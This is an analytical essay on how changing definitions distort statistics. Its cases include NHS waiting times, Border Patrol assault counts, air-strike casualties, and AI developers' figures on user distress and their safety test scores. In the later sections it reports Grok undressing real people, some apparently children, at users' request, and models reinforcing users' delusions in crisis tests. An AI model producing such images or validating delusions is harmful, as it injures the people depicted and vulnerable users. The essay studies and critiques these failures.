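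Measuring waits from the decision to admit made the level look far better but, more surprisingly, made the deterioration look far worse. In 2024/25 long waits rose by 21% when measured from the decision to admit, but by only 7% when measured from arrival. Since 2020/21 the first count has grown about 38-fold and the second about sixfold, although 2020/21 was a pandemic year and a poor baseline.

NHS England had collected the data from arrival for years, but began publishing them only in 2023, after the doctors' campaign, as Patient Safety Learning reported. The figure for that February was 125,505, more than double the highest monthly count under the old measure. Emergency doctors have an interest in showing how overstretched their departments are, but they made their case with the health service's own numbers. Until 2023, NHS England held both figures and regularly released the smaller one,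 so the problem was selective publication as well as definition.

### Does the four-hour target measure care?

England's best-known emergency care target originally required hospitals to admit, transfer or send home 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. The four-hour clock stops when a patient gets a bed on a ward, whether or not anyone has treated them.

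Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the government's system of targets, under which managers could lose their jobs over poor results. They define gaming as "reactive subversion", such as "hitting the target and missing the point". When a hospital reports that it has met a target, they argue, ministers can't tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. Unmeasured care may have worsened. Staff may have met the target but defeated its purpose. Or the hospital may have missed the target and hidden the failure, either by exploiting an ambiguous definition or by inventing data.

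In one of their examples, the government expected family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In 2005 a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many practices had responded by refusing to book anything further ahead. Every appointment at such a practice meets the target without anyone falsifying a record, but patients can't book a visit for next week.

Some UK emergency departments met waiting-time targets by moving patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or by stopping the clock on patients who were still in the department. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019), a study of New Zealand's six-hour version of the target, describes the gaming in England as well documented.

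Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a very different conclusion about the four-hour target. They searched data from all 155 English hospital trusts for gaming and for signs of neglect in work the target didn't cover. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted. This is strong evidence against the view that hospitals improved waiting times by widely neglecting other work. It is weaker evidence that no one manipulated the recorded waiting times, because a ward that exists only on paper can look like a real one in a hospital's returns.

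The later study *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) helps to reconcile the two positions. The researchers used individual records from 2011 to 2013, when a hospital that missed the target for the week paid about $300 for each late patient and received average revenue of $140 a patient. Without a target, the number of patients who leave should change smoothly from one minute to the next, but there was a very large spike at four hours. The researchers estimated the smooth curve expected without the target and compared it with the real one.

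They estimate that the target cut the waits of the patients it affected by 19 minutes, or 8%. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more people, some of whom used so few resources on the ward that their admissions looked like "placeholders" to end the recorded wait. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. Deaths fell more at the levels of severity where waits had shortened more, and the fall did not vary with how full the wards were, so the researchers infer that shorter waits saved lives and extra admissions did not. They assume that the patients whom hospitals hurried through resembled the others. Hospital records support this for the characteristics they include, but can't rule out differences in other characteristics.

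Kelman and Friedman therefore seem right that waits really fell, and Bevan and Hood seem right that a met target can hide decisions made to meet the time limit. The four-hour rate is good evidence of how soon people left the emergency department, but not of how soon they got the treatment they needed.

The rate also depends on which departments it covers. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*, major departments dealt with 60% of patients within four hours in early 2026, while minor injury units and other small sites managed 97%. At those rates, if a major department with 1,000 patients started to include 500 visits to a nearby minor unit, its result would rise from 60% to 72% without shortening any patient's wait. In 2018 the health service reviewed how hospitals reported minor-unit activity after the UK Statistics Authority, the watchdog for official figures, raised concerns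 about changes in recording. The Authority was satisfied by that November, though the Nuffield Trust reports that some doubts about the data remain.

### What counts as one assault

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, reported 786 assaults on Border Patrol agents in fiscal year 2017, up 73% from 454 the year before. The Intercept's *How the Border Patrol Faked Statistics Showing a 73 Percent Rise* (2018) reports that a spokesperson, explaining the total, described an incident in Texas in which six people attacked seven agents with rocks, bottles and tree branches. The agency had multiplied seven agents by six attackers by three kinds of object and recorded 126 assaults.

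Police forces usually count the officers assaulted, which would give seven. A former head of internal affairs at the agency said that five rocks thrown at one agent used to count as one assault. The multiplication makes sense only if every attacker threw all three kinds of object at every agent, which seems unlikely. Nothing suggests that anyone invented an agent or an attacker, and the agency explained its arithmetic when a reporter asked, so "faked" is a little strong for this incident.

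The FBI went on publishing the number of agents assaulted, so the old and new units can be set side by side.

| Fiscal year | Border agency's count | FBI's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 555 | 555 |
| 2013 | 468 | 468 |
| 2014 | 373 | 373 |
| 2015 | 378 | 349 |
| 2016 | 454 | 397 |

The agency phased in the new method by location between October 2014 and early 2016, without public discussion. In November 2016 the head of the Border Patrol told a Senate committee that assaults had risen 200% in a year, and in 2018 Vice President Mike Pence cited the 73% rise while arguing for a border wall. The agency defended its method as "the most transparent method of reporting", but that is harder to accept because it did not publish the number of agents assaulted alongside its assault figures.

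The incident in Texas added 119 extra assaults to the count, more than a third of the year's increase. Without them the rise would have been 47%. The Intercept considered more than 300 of that year's assaults in the Rio Grande Valley suspicious, and removing 300 would leave a rise of 7%. That figure is a rough guess, because The Intercept identified many of the suspicious assaults from an unusually high number of assaults per incident. Still, most of the reported surge probably came from the new unit of counting.

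The same unit can push a figure down. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues Use of Force Statistics for Fiscal Year 2018* records that the agency reported a 22% rise in incidents involving assaults for 2018 and a 6% fall in "singular assaults". Multiplication inflates the count for large brawls, so the total can drop when there are fewer large brawls, even if agents face more attacks overall. The agency reported both numbers, but an official could truthfully have announced only the rise or only the fall.

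The data also had errors in the other direction. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in *Assaults on CBP and ICE Law Enforcement Officers* that officers did not always report attempted assaults, even when the rules required it. Within the department, Customs and Border Protection also defined assault differently from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. The inspector general concluded that the data couldn't show whether assaults had gone up or down.

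In September 2026 the department announced that assaults on ICE personnel had risen by 1,649%, from 37 in the first 20 months of the Biden administration to 647 in the first 20 months of the second Trump administration (*DHS Reports 1,600% Rise in Assaults on ICE* (2026) reproduces the release). The percentage is calculated correctly. But when Michigan Public (2025) asked about an earlier claim of a 1,000% rise, a spokesperson declined to give the source or the method. The LA Times' *Attacks on ICE up 1,000%?* examined court records from five cities and found that most of the alleged attacks on federal officers caused no injury. In about 42% of cases people had shoved, spat on or flailed at officers, or thrown water bottles. Such acts can legally be assaults, but the public can't tell whether the agency counted them as readily in 2021. The department's figures are also counts rather than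 rates, so more arrests would raise them even if each arrest were no more dangerous.

### How much proof a death needs

A US-led coalition has carried out air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria since 2014, and has confirmed killing 1,475 civilians in 368 incidents. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, estimates that the coalition killed between 8,264 and 13,360 civilians in 1,561 incidents (Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*). The coalition and Airwars differ mainly over how to treat cases that nobody can settle.

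Airwars collects local reports and grades them. Its estimate includes deaths that the coalition has confirmed and deaths whose reporting Airwars rates "fair". It leaves out up to 2,821 deaths with "weak" reporting and up to 12,584 that are "contested". If it accepted every local allegation, its upper figure would be 29,841. The total for one bombing campaign can therefore range from about 1,500 to about 30,000, depending on how much proof the person counting requires.

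The coalition often rejected allegations for lack of detail. In a 2022 article for Responsible Statecraft, Airwars reviewed 70 cases from 2016 and 2017 in which the coalition had asked it for more information. Airwars matched its replies to declassified military assessments and found that the coalition had accepted three cases and judged the other 67 "non-credible", citing objections such as "no specific information". Airwars took this as a sign that the military was dismissing good evidence, but the coalition presumably asked for help with its least certain cases, so a low acceptance rate is not surprising. Across the whole campaign, the coalition has confirmed about a quarter as many incidents as Airwars counts.

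Each side has evidence that the other lacks. The coalition knows where and when its aircraft struck, while Airwars has witnesses' accounts and the names of 3,811 victims. A high standard of proof is sensible when a government is accepting responsibility for a particular death, but it works badly for estimating a total because every case below the standard counts as zero. If each of the 67 rejected cases had only a 20% chance of being real, we would expect about 13 to be real, but the official total includes none of them.

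Britain's Royal Air Force claimed that between 2014 and early 2019 it killed or injured 4,617 enemy fighters and killed one civilian, according to The Conversation. That is hard to believe unless the air force required much more proof to count a civilian than to count a fighter. A force also finds few civilian deaths if it has no good way of looking for them. In April 2026 a review by Britain's Ministry of Defence recommended new procedures for tracking and investigating civilian harm. Airwars read this as an admission that the ministry lacked the tools to do so.

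The coalition's figure of 1,475 is best read as a minimum. Airwars' range is a better estimate of the total, although it relies on reports from places where neither side could easily investigate.

### A test for drift

Definitions can change without any intent to mislead, and England's move to counting from arrival was an improvement. To judge whether a figure changed because of its definition or because of real events, readers can check whether the organisation applied both the old and new definitions to the same data, and whether it announced the new definition before it knew the result.

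With both definitions applied to the same year, anyone can separate the two effects:

new count in year 2 ÷ old count in year 1 = (old count in year 2 ÷ old count in year 1) × (new count in year 2 ÷ old count in year 2).

The border agency's count rose by 22% between 2014 and 2016, from 373 to 454. The FBI's figure of 397 provides the missing 2016 count under the old method. By that method, the number of agents assaulted rose by 6%, and the new method added a further 14%. Outsiders could not have calculated this if the FBI had stopped publishing its figures.

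A single year of overlap between an old and a new definition may not be enough to convert one count into the other. In England the count of long waits from arrival was 21 times the older count in 2020/21 and 3.5 times in 2024/25. Someone who applied the 2020/21 ratio to the older count for 2024/25 would have estimated over 11 million long waits, about six times the real number. Recalculating the whole series is safer. When 14 hospital trusts stopped reporting four-hour results in 2019 to test a different measure, statisticians removed those trusts from the national series back to 2011/12, so that later results covered the same hospitals as earlier ones.

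Announcing a change early matters because an organisation that can see the results under several reasonable definitions can pick the one whose result it prefers. If there were five independent definitions, each as likely to show a rise as a fall, the chance that at least one showed a fall would be 97%. The real chance is lower because results based on the same events tend to move together, but the organisation still has an advantage that readers can't see. An early public commitment removes that advantage, whether the rule concerns a hospital's clock or a risk threshold in an AI developer's safety framework.

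The English contract that set the new 12-hour rule came out in March 2022, just before the year it covered. NHS England already had data on waits measured from arrival, so it could have known roughly what the new figures would be. That is less worrying than usual, because the change made the service look worse. The Border Patrol's change is more worrying, because the agency told nobody in advance and publicised the new totals once they had risen.

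An organisation that fails the test may still be honest, but it has the underlying records, so it should have to show that its comparison is fair. Homeland Security could have done this for its claimed 1,000% rise in assaults by applying one written definition to both periods and publishing the two totals.

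## Can developers' counts of harm among users be trusted?

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also claimed that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's model, had cut poor responses in these situations by 65% to 80%. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the figures, but journalists and researchers have used them in their own work.

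### What OpenAI counted

| Sign of trouble | Weekly users | Messages | Claimed fall in poor responses | Fall found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

The claimed reductions come from real traffic and compare the update with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August. The clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations.

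Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the weekly shares of affected users by ChatGPT's 800 million users. That gives 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond with the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

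For suicide, the user and message columns use different definitions. The user column counts anyone with a conversation that contains "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The message column is much broader, because it counts any message with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Under the message definition, the share of users would probably be well above 0.15%.

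These shares measure how many people seem to be in distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed, and many of those people would be in distress without it. Platformer mentions that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and includes people who told nobody, while OpenAI's covers one week and only what people typed, so comparing them can't show whether ChatGPT users are better or worse off than other people.

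To count harm, a reader would need to know how many people in distress got a bad answer. OpenAI published only the percentage by which bad answers fell, not the rate they fell from, so its announcement is consistent with very different counts. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent used to get at least one bad answer in a week, a 65% fall would take the number from 120,000 to 42,000. If the old rate was 1%, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200.

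When developers don't report a number, researchers who need it have to guess. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates the ratio of good to bad responses from OpenAI's figures by "making simplifying assumptions", then assumes that similar ratios hold more widely. Estimates like this can also make a single measurement look like a trend. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, so anyone who applies the same share to both dates will find a sixfold rise in troubled users, regardless of how the actual share changed.

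### False alarms and missed cases

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the figures significantly. The formula for a classifier's measured rate, solved for the true rate, shows how much:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The table applies it to the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning, assuming that the classifier catches 80% of true cases. That value and all the specificities are invented.

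| Specificity | True share of users | People, out of 800 million | Flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | None | 0% |
| 99.9% | About 0.06% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.95% | About 0.13% | 1 million | 67% |
| 99.99% | About 0.18% | 1.4 million | 93% |

A published figure of 0.15% would be more than twice the true share if the classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000. The figure would be too low if the classifier wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, because it would then miss more cases than it wrongly flagged. If the true share stayed at 0.125% but the classifier went from wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the published share would rise from 0.15% to 0.20%.

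OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its actual error rates. Its footnote on false alarms uses the terms precision, the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category, and recall, also called sensitivity. Those two numbers would allow a simpler correction, in which the true share equals the observed share multiplied by precision and divided by recall.

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, would be easy to measure. Clinicians could estimate it to within about three percentage points by reading 1,000 randomly chosen flagged cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages, but reading 1,000 cases doesn't require a large team. Recall, the share of real cases that are flagged, is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among hundreds of millions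 of ordinary users.

The closest outside evidence comes from a different tool, OpenAI's moderation service for programmers. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested it on posts sorted by severity of suicide risk and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The service scored above 0.7 on suicide attempts, although it over-predicted them, and only 0.154 on suicidal thoughts. Every other method tested also did badly on suicidal thoughts, and the sample had only 54 such cases. There is no evidence that OpenAI used this service for its estimates, so its scores can't go into the formula. But they suggest that specificity of 99.9% would be hard to achieve if the tool has to distinguish general despair from suicidal thinking.

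When developers count users, people who send more messages are more likely to be flagged wrongly, because the classifier can make a mistake on each message. If it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, then each week it will wrongly flag about 0.01% of people who send ten messages and 0.1% of people who send a hundred. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people use ChatGPT more often over time. The reported share of users with signs of distress could therefore rise even if neither the classifier nor anyone's mental health changed.

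The definition can change the count even more than the errors do. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They counted 0.21% of conversations as concerning mental health when they required a real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. They counted 4.90%, 23 times as many, when they accepted even a peripheral mention of the subject.

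McBain and colleagues also published their classifier's error rates, 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which makes their result easier to criticise than OpenAI's. With these rates, the formula converts the flagged share of 4.90% into a true share slightly below zero, which is impossible. The rates come from 370 conversations that people labelled. The researchers describe this sample as random, but the published rates imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of it, nearly three times the share in the full collection. Either the sample was unusual or the test used a different cut-off. If specificity in the full collection was 97%, the true share would be about 2.3%. Published error rates are therefore useful only if they come from conversations like those being counted.

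Survey estimates vary even more. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that the reported share of AI users who use it for such support ranges from 3% to 70%. Their own estimate is 27%, and they attribute much of the spread to the lack of standard definitions.

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's detection of distress only indirectly, through the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents when a teenager on a linked account seems to be at risk. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, complained that the public doesn't know how often these alerts fail. The institute then tested them. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered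 eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

These failures are worrying for parents, but they don't show how sensitive the detection behind the 0.15% figure is. OpenAI presumably wants stronger evidence to contact a parent than to count a case in a statistic, and a fault in the account link could stop an alert even if the classifier worked.

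### Did poor responses really fall?

The claimed fall of 65% to 80% is in responses that "do not fully comply with desired behavior under our taxonomies". The taxonomies are OpenAI's written guides to what a good or bad answer looks like, and OpenAI used them both to train the model and to grade it. That is a sensible way to build a product, but the model could have improved more at following the guides than at helping people, which is the problem Goodhart described.

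The clinicians provide a partial check. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the newer model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI calls these clinicians independent, but they belong to a network that it assembled. Members of that network also wrote ideal responses for the model to learn from, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the same people did both.

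The clinicians' smaller numbers are a doubtful correction to OpenAI's larger ones, because the baselines and conversations were different and the clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's improvement could be larger than its clinicians measured, since random disagreement shrinks a measured improvement. Suppose undesired responses actually fell from 40% to 10%, a fall of three quarters, and each clinician misjudged 15% of responses, which would produce about this much disagreement. The clinicians would then record a fall from 43% to 22%, or about half.

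Better evidence came in August 2026, when Transluce published its test with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. More than 30 clinical experts from outside organisations helped to define and validate the behaviours, so OpenAI did not set the standard alone. The results make it hard to believe that the improvement since GPT-4o exists only in OpenAI's own grading. They don't test the 65% figure, which concerns two versions of GPT-5 a few weeks apart.

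### One snapshot and its critics

A week after the announcement, Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies. They objected that OpenAI hadn't explained its choice of categories, described its method in detail or promised regular updates. They also said that occasional blog posts with "self-selected metrics" were no substitute for a consistent series, and asked whether the clinicians could influence the company when their advice conflicted with making money.

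The complaint about categories is only partly fair. OpenAI explained that it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. It gave no reason for leaving out substance abuse, which was the critics' example. Their other objections are sound. In particular, OpenAI warned about comparability but did not promise to apply the old and new methods to the same week.

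DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints a New York Times essay by Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI. Two weeks before OpenAI released its figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler objected that the figures included no earlier period, so nobody could tell whether the problems had shrunk. He wanted regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

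OpenAI may not have had earlier figures to publish. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for self-harm or distress. But OpenAI must have measured the August model's responses in some way to claim a 65% improvement over it, and it could have run its new classifier on older conversations if it still had them.

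OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the next model, also reported early measurements from live use for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But the company's two later updates give no new weekly shares. The February update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), describes new ways of simulating long conversations, a planned feature for notifying a trusted contact, and lawsuits. The May update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports improvements of 16% to 52% on difficult internal tests but omits the starting scores.

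Without a second measurement of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, we can't tell whether their number has risen or fallen. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of them still show these signs, the number has grown from 1.2 million to 1.5 million. The share would have to fall to 0.12% to keep the number level.

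OpenAI has answered some of its critics in other ways. It worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop MentalHealthBench, a public test of how well models handle conversations about mental health. Transluce has also published a dataset based on usage information that OpenAI and Anthropic shared with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Researchers still want the usage records themselves, and an article that UC Riverside republished calls it "grantwashing" for OpenAI to give small research grants while withholding those records.

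The evidence in this case shows unclear definitions and missing error rates, but not gaming. OpenAI volunteered figures that led to headlines about a million suicidal users, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide a problem. It is more troubling that OpenAI has gone so long without updating those figures. It updates its public data on ChatGPT use, so it knows how to maintain a series, and the lawsuits from families give it an obvious reason not to publish a worse number. That motive does not prove that OpenAI is publishing selectively. Repeating the October 2025 estimates with the same classifier would resolve the question.

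### What Anthropic counts as emotional support

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", its term for personal exchanges in which people seek emotional or psychological support. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The 2.9% is about 19 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but this doesn't show that Claude's users are more troubled than ChatGPT's, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI was looking for signs of crisis. Anthropic was measuring a kind of use, most of it presumably harmless, that includes advice about relationships, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Someone who asks how to apologise to a sister would be counted.

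A closer comparison is OpenAI's September 2025 estimate that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The units still differ, because Anthropic counted conversations. If emotional conversations are longer than average, they make up a larger share of messages than of conversations, so converting both figures to the same unit could widen the gap.

Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and ended with 131,484 affective ones. It first removed conversations about creating content, such as stories and fictional dialogues, reasoning that people were using Claude as a tool rather than a partner. It also removed roleplay with fewer than four user messages. Both rules are reasonable for a study of companionship, but they lower the count of affective conversations.

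Anthropic's rule about fiction would work badly in a study of harm. Transluce found that recent models still agree to help with creative writing about suicide when details suggest that the story may be about the user. Anthropic's rule could exclude such a conversation as content creation before anyone asked whether the user was in distress. This unclear boundary would also make it easy for a developer to game the classification, although nothing suggests that Anthropic drew the line there for that purpose.

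Anthropic published its rules, and a reader who knows them can see that the 2.9% is the share of conversations in which people sought support during the sampled period. This case shows neither gaming nor an unclear definition, but others may misstate the figure when they shorten it. "Only 2.9% of people use Claude for emotional support" would be wrong, because someone who seeks comfort in one of 50 conversations a month uses Claude for support, even though that is only 2% of their conversations.

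### The surge in AI-related child-abuse reports

US law requires online companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. Companies can mark a report as involving generative AI. NCMEC received 67,000 such reports in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Many people took these counts as a measure of how much abuse imagery AI was generating.

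But the New York Times reported in July 2025 that about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that they came from scans in which Amazon compared images it had collected from outside sources to train its AI models with a database of known abuse material. Amazon said it removed what it found before training. These reports involved AI because Amazon had meant to train a model on the data, not because a model had produced the images. For the whole of 2025, NCMEC counted more than a million AI-related reports and attributed the vast majority to Amazon.

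| | Reports per half-year, 2024 average | First half of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related reports | 33,500 | 485,000 | 14-fold |
| Without Amazon's 380,000 | 33,500 | 105,000 | 3-fold |

The second row assumes that Amazon contributed no reports in 2024. If it did contribute some, reports from everyone else grew more than threefold. The rise was steep either way, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the problem along with the headline number. The remaining reports, about 75,000 of which came from OpenAI, are also mixed, since they can include users who upload old photographs to a chatbot as well as users who try to generate new ones.

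Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately set a low threshold for a match, and so expected many false positives. That is defensible for cleaning training data, where discarding a harmless image does little harm, but it works badly for counting crimes. The reports also didn't help investigators much, because Amazon couldn't supply details of where the images came from, and NCMEC said it could not act on them.

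An unclear category, rather than gaming, explains this surge. Amazon had nothing to gain from appearing to be the country's largest source of AI-related abuse reports. In Washington, commanders under pressure moved crimes out of the categories that the public could see, whereas Amazon's thorough search raised the count in a visible category. A rival that never scanned its training data would have reported nothing and looked better. NCMEC could remove most of the confusion by splitting the category into images that a model generated, images that users uploaded, attempts to generate images, and matches in training data.

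### Counting Grok's images from outside

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women and girls to show them wearing bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them, which they can't do with private conversations.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
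| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Estimated sexualised images | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |
| Share | 41% | 65% |
| Who counts | Women | Women, men and children |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued unsuccessfully in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and scaled up the result to estimate that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images. Its definition of "sexualised" included images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The count could therefore include both a picture of an imaginary model on a beach, requested by an adult, and a photograph of a real woman whom a stranger had used Grok to undress. The group did not examine the prompts, so its figure does not estimate how many people Grok harmed.

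The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That is 0.5% of the total, so the sample would have included only about 100 such images. With so few, sampling error alone is about 20% either way, and judging age from a generated picture adds more uncertainty. An estimate 20% lower would still be more than 18,000 images in 11 days.

On 14 January 2026 Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had generated. The outside counts don't directly contradict this, because a child in a bikini isn't naked. But a few days earlier the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child-abuse imagery, had said that its analysts found sexualised and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Musk's statement could still be literally true, since it concerned only what he knew and used the narrowest category.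 It didn't address the complaint, which was mostly about Grok undressing people to their underwear.

X also announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Neither statement included figures for how many such images Grok had made, how many it had refused to make, or how far the number fell afterwards. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get sexualised images from it, even when they told it that the people pictured had not consented.

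The only number on offer was Musk's zero, so it would be wrong to call this gaming of a figure. The problem was that its narrow definition excluded nearly everything people were complaining about. The two outside estimates also depend on their definitions, but their authors explained what they had counted, and both put the rate at which Grok posted sexualised images at 200,000 a day or more. Neither estimate covers images that people made privately in Grok's own app, which only xAI could have counted.

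## Do safety scores and risk thresholds keep their meaning?

Developers also test their models on prepared conversations and publish the scores. In October 2025, alongside its estimates of how many users show signs of distress, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on a test about suicide and self-harm had risen from 77% to 91%.

### What a rise from 77% to 91% measures

OpenAI ran more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm through the August and October versions of GPT-5. An automated grader judged whether each answer complied with the company's guide to good and bad answers. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. If a model scores 91%, the share of suicidal users who get a bad answer is presumably much lower than 9%, but nobody can calculate it from the score.

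A higher test score doesn't guarantee better answers overall. Suppose one in 100 conversations about suicide is as hard as those in the test, and the old model failed in 0.5% of the ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.73%. If the new model scored 14 points higher on the test but failed in 0.7% of the ordinary conversations, the overall rate would rise to 0.78%.

OpenAI's estimates from real traffic suggest that this did not happen.

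| Subject | Bad answers on the test, August | Bad answers on the test, October | Fall on the test | Claimed fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

On two of the three subjects, the test shows a bigger improvement than the traffic does. The choice of test conversations may be one reason. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, which puts the old model at a disadvantage. In an extreme case, two equally good models could each fail 10% of conversations but never the same ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%.

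The addendum also has different self-harm scores for the same two versions of GPT-5. The share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for instructions. The 77% can't be an average of 87.4% and 80.5%, since both are higher, so it must come from a different test or a stricter standard. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Its figures from that one day show an improvement of 6, 9 or 14 points, depending on which scores are used.

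### One test through successive system cards

The addendum's self-harm scores come from Production Benchmarks, a set of tests that OpenAI bases on challenging examples from real use. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from an older, easier set because recent models scored close to 100% on it. Replacing a test that no longer separates good models from better ones is sensible, but scores on the new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

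Sixteen days after the earlier addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave different scores in the new series for the same August and October versions. The self-harm intent scores, previously 87.4% for August and 93.3% for October, both became 89.3%, so the reported improvement disappeared. The August version's score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 68.8%. OpenAI gave no reason for either change.

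OpenAI kept changing the tests in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), August 2026 card for *GPT-5.6* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Card | Change | Old and new side by side? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Merged the two self-harm scores | GPT-5.1 has scores in both forms, across two cards |
| March 2026 | Replaced fixed tests of mental health and emotional reliance with simulated conversations; added a simulated test of self-harm | Both kinds of test for self-harm only; older models re-run on the new tests |
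| May 2026 | Merged "hate" and "harassment"; renamed "violence" as "gore" | Older models re-run, but no old-style scores for the new model |
| August 2026 | Warned that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable | Older models re-run |
| September 2026 | Renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and applied it to actions as well as answers | New model compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |

Individual models' scores on the fixed self-harm test changed between December and August, although the test kept the same name. The table shows the scores for four versions of Instant, the faster type of GPT-5 model.

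| Card | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92.5% | 93.8% | – | – |
| March 2026 | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% | – |
| May 2026 | 83.6% | 93.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| August 2026 | – | – | 84.6% | 84.4% |

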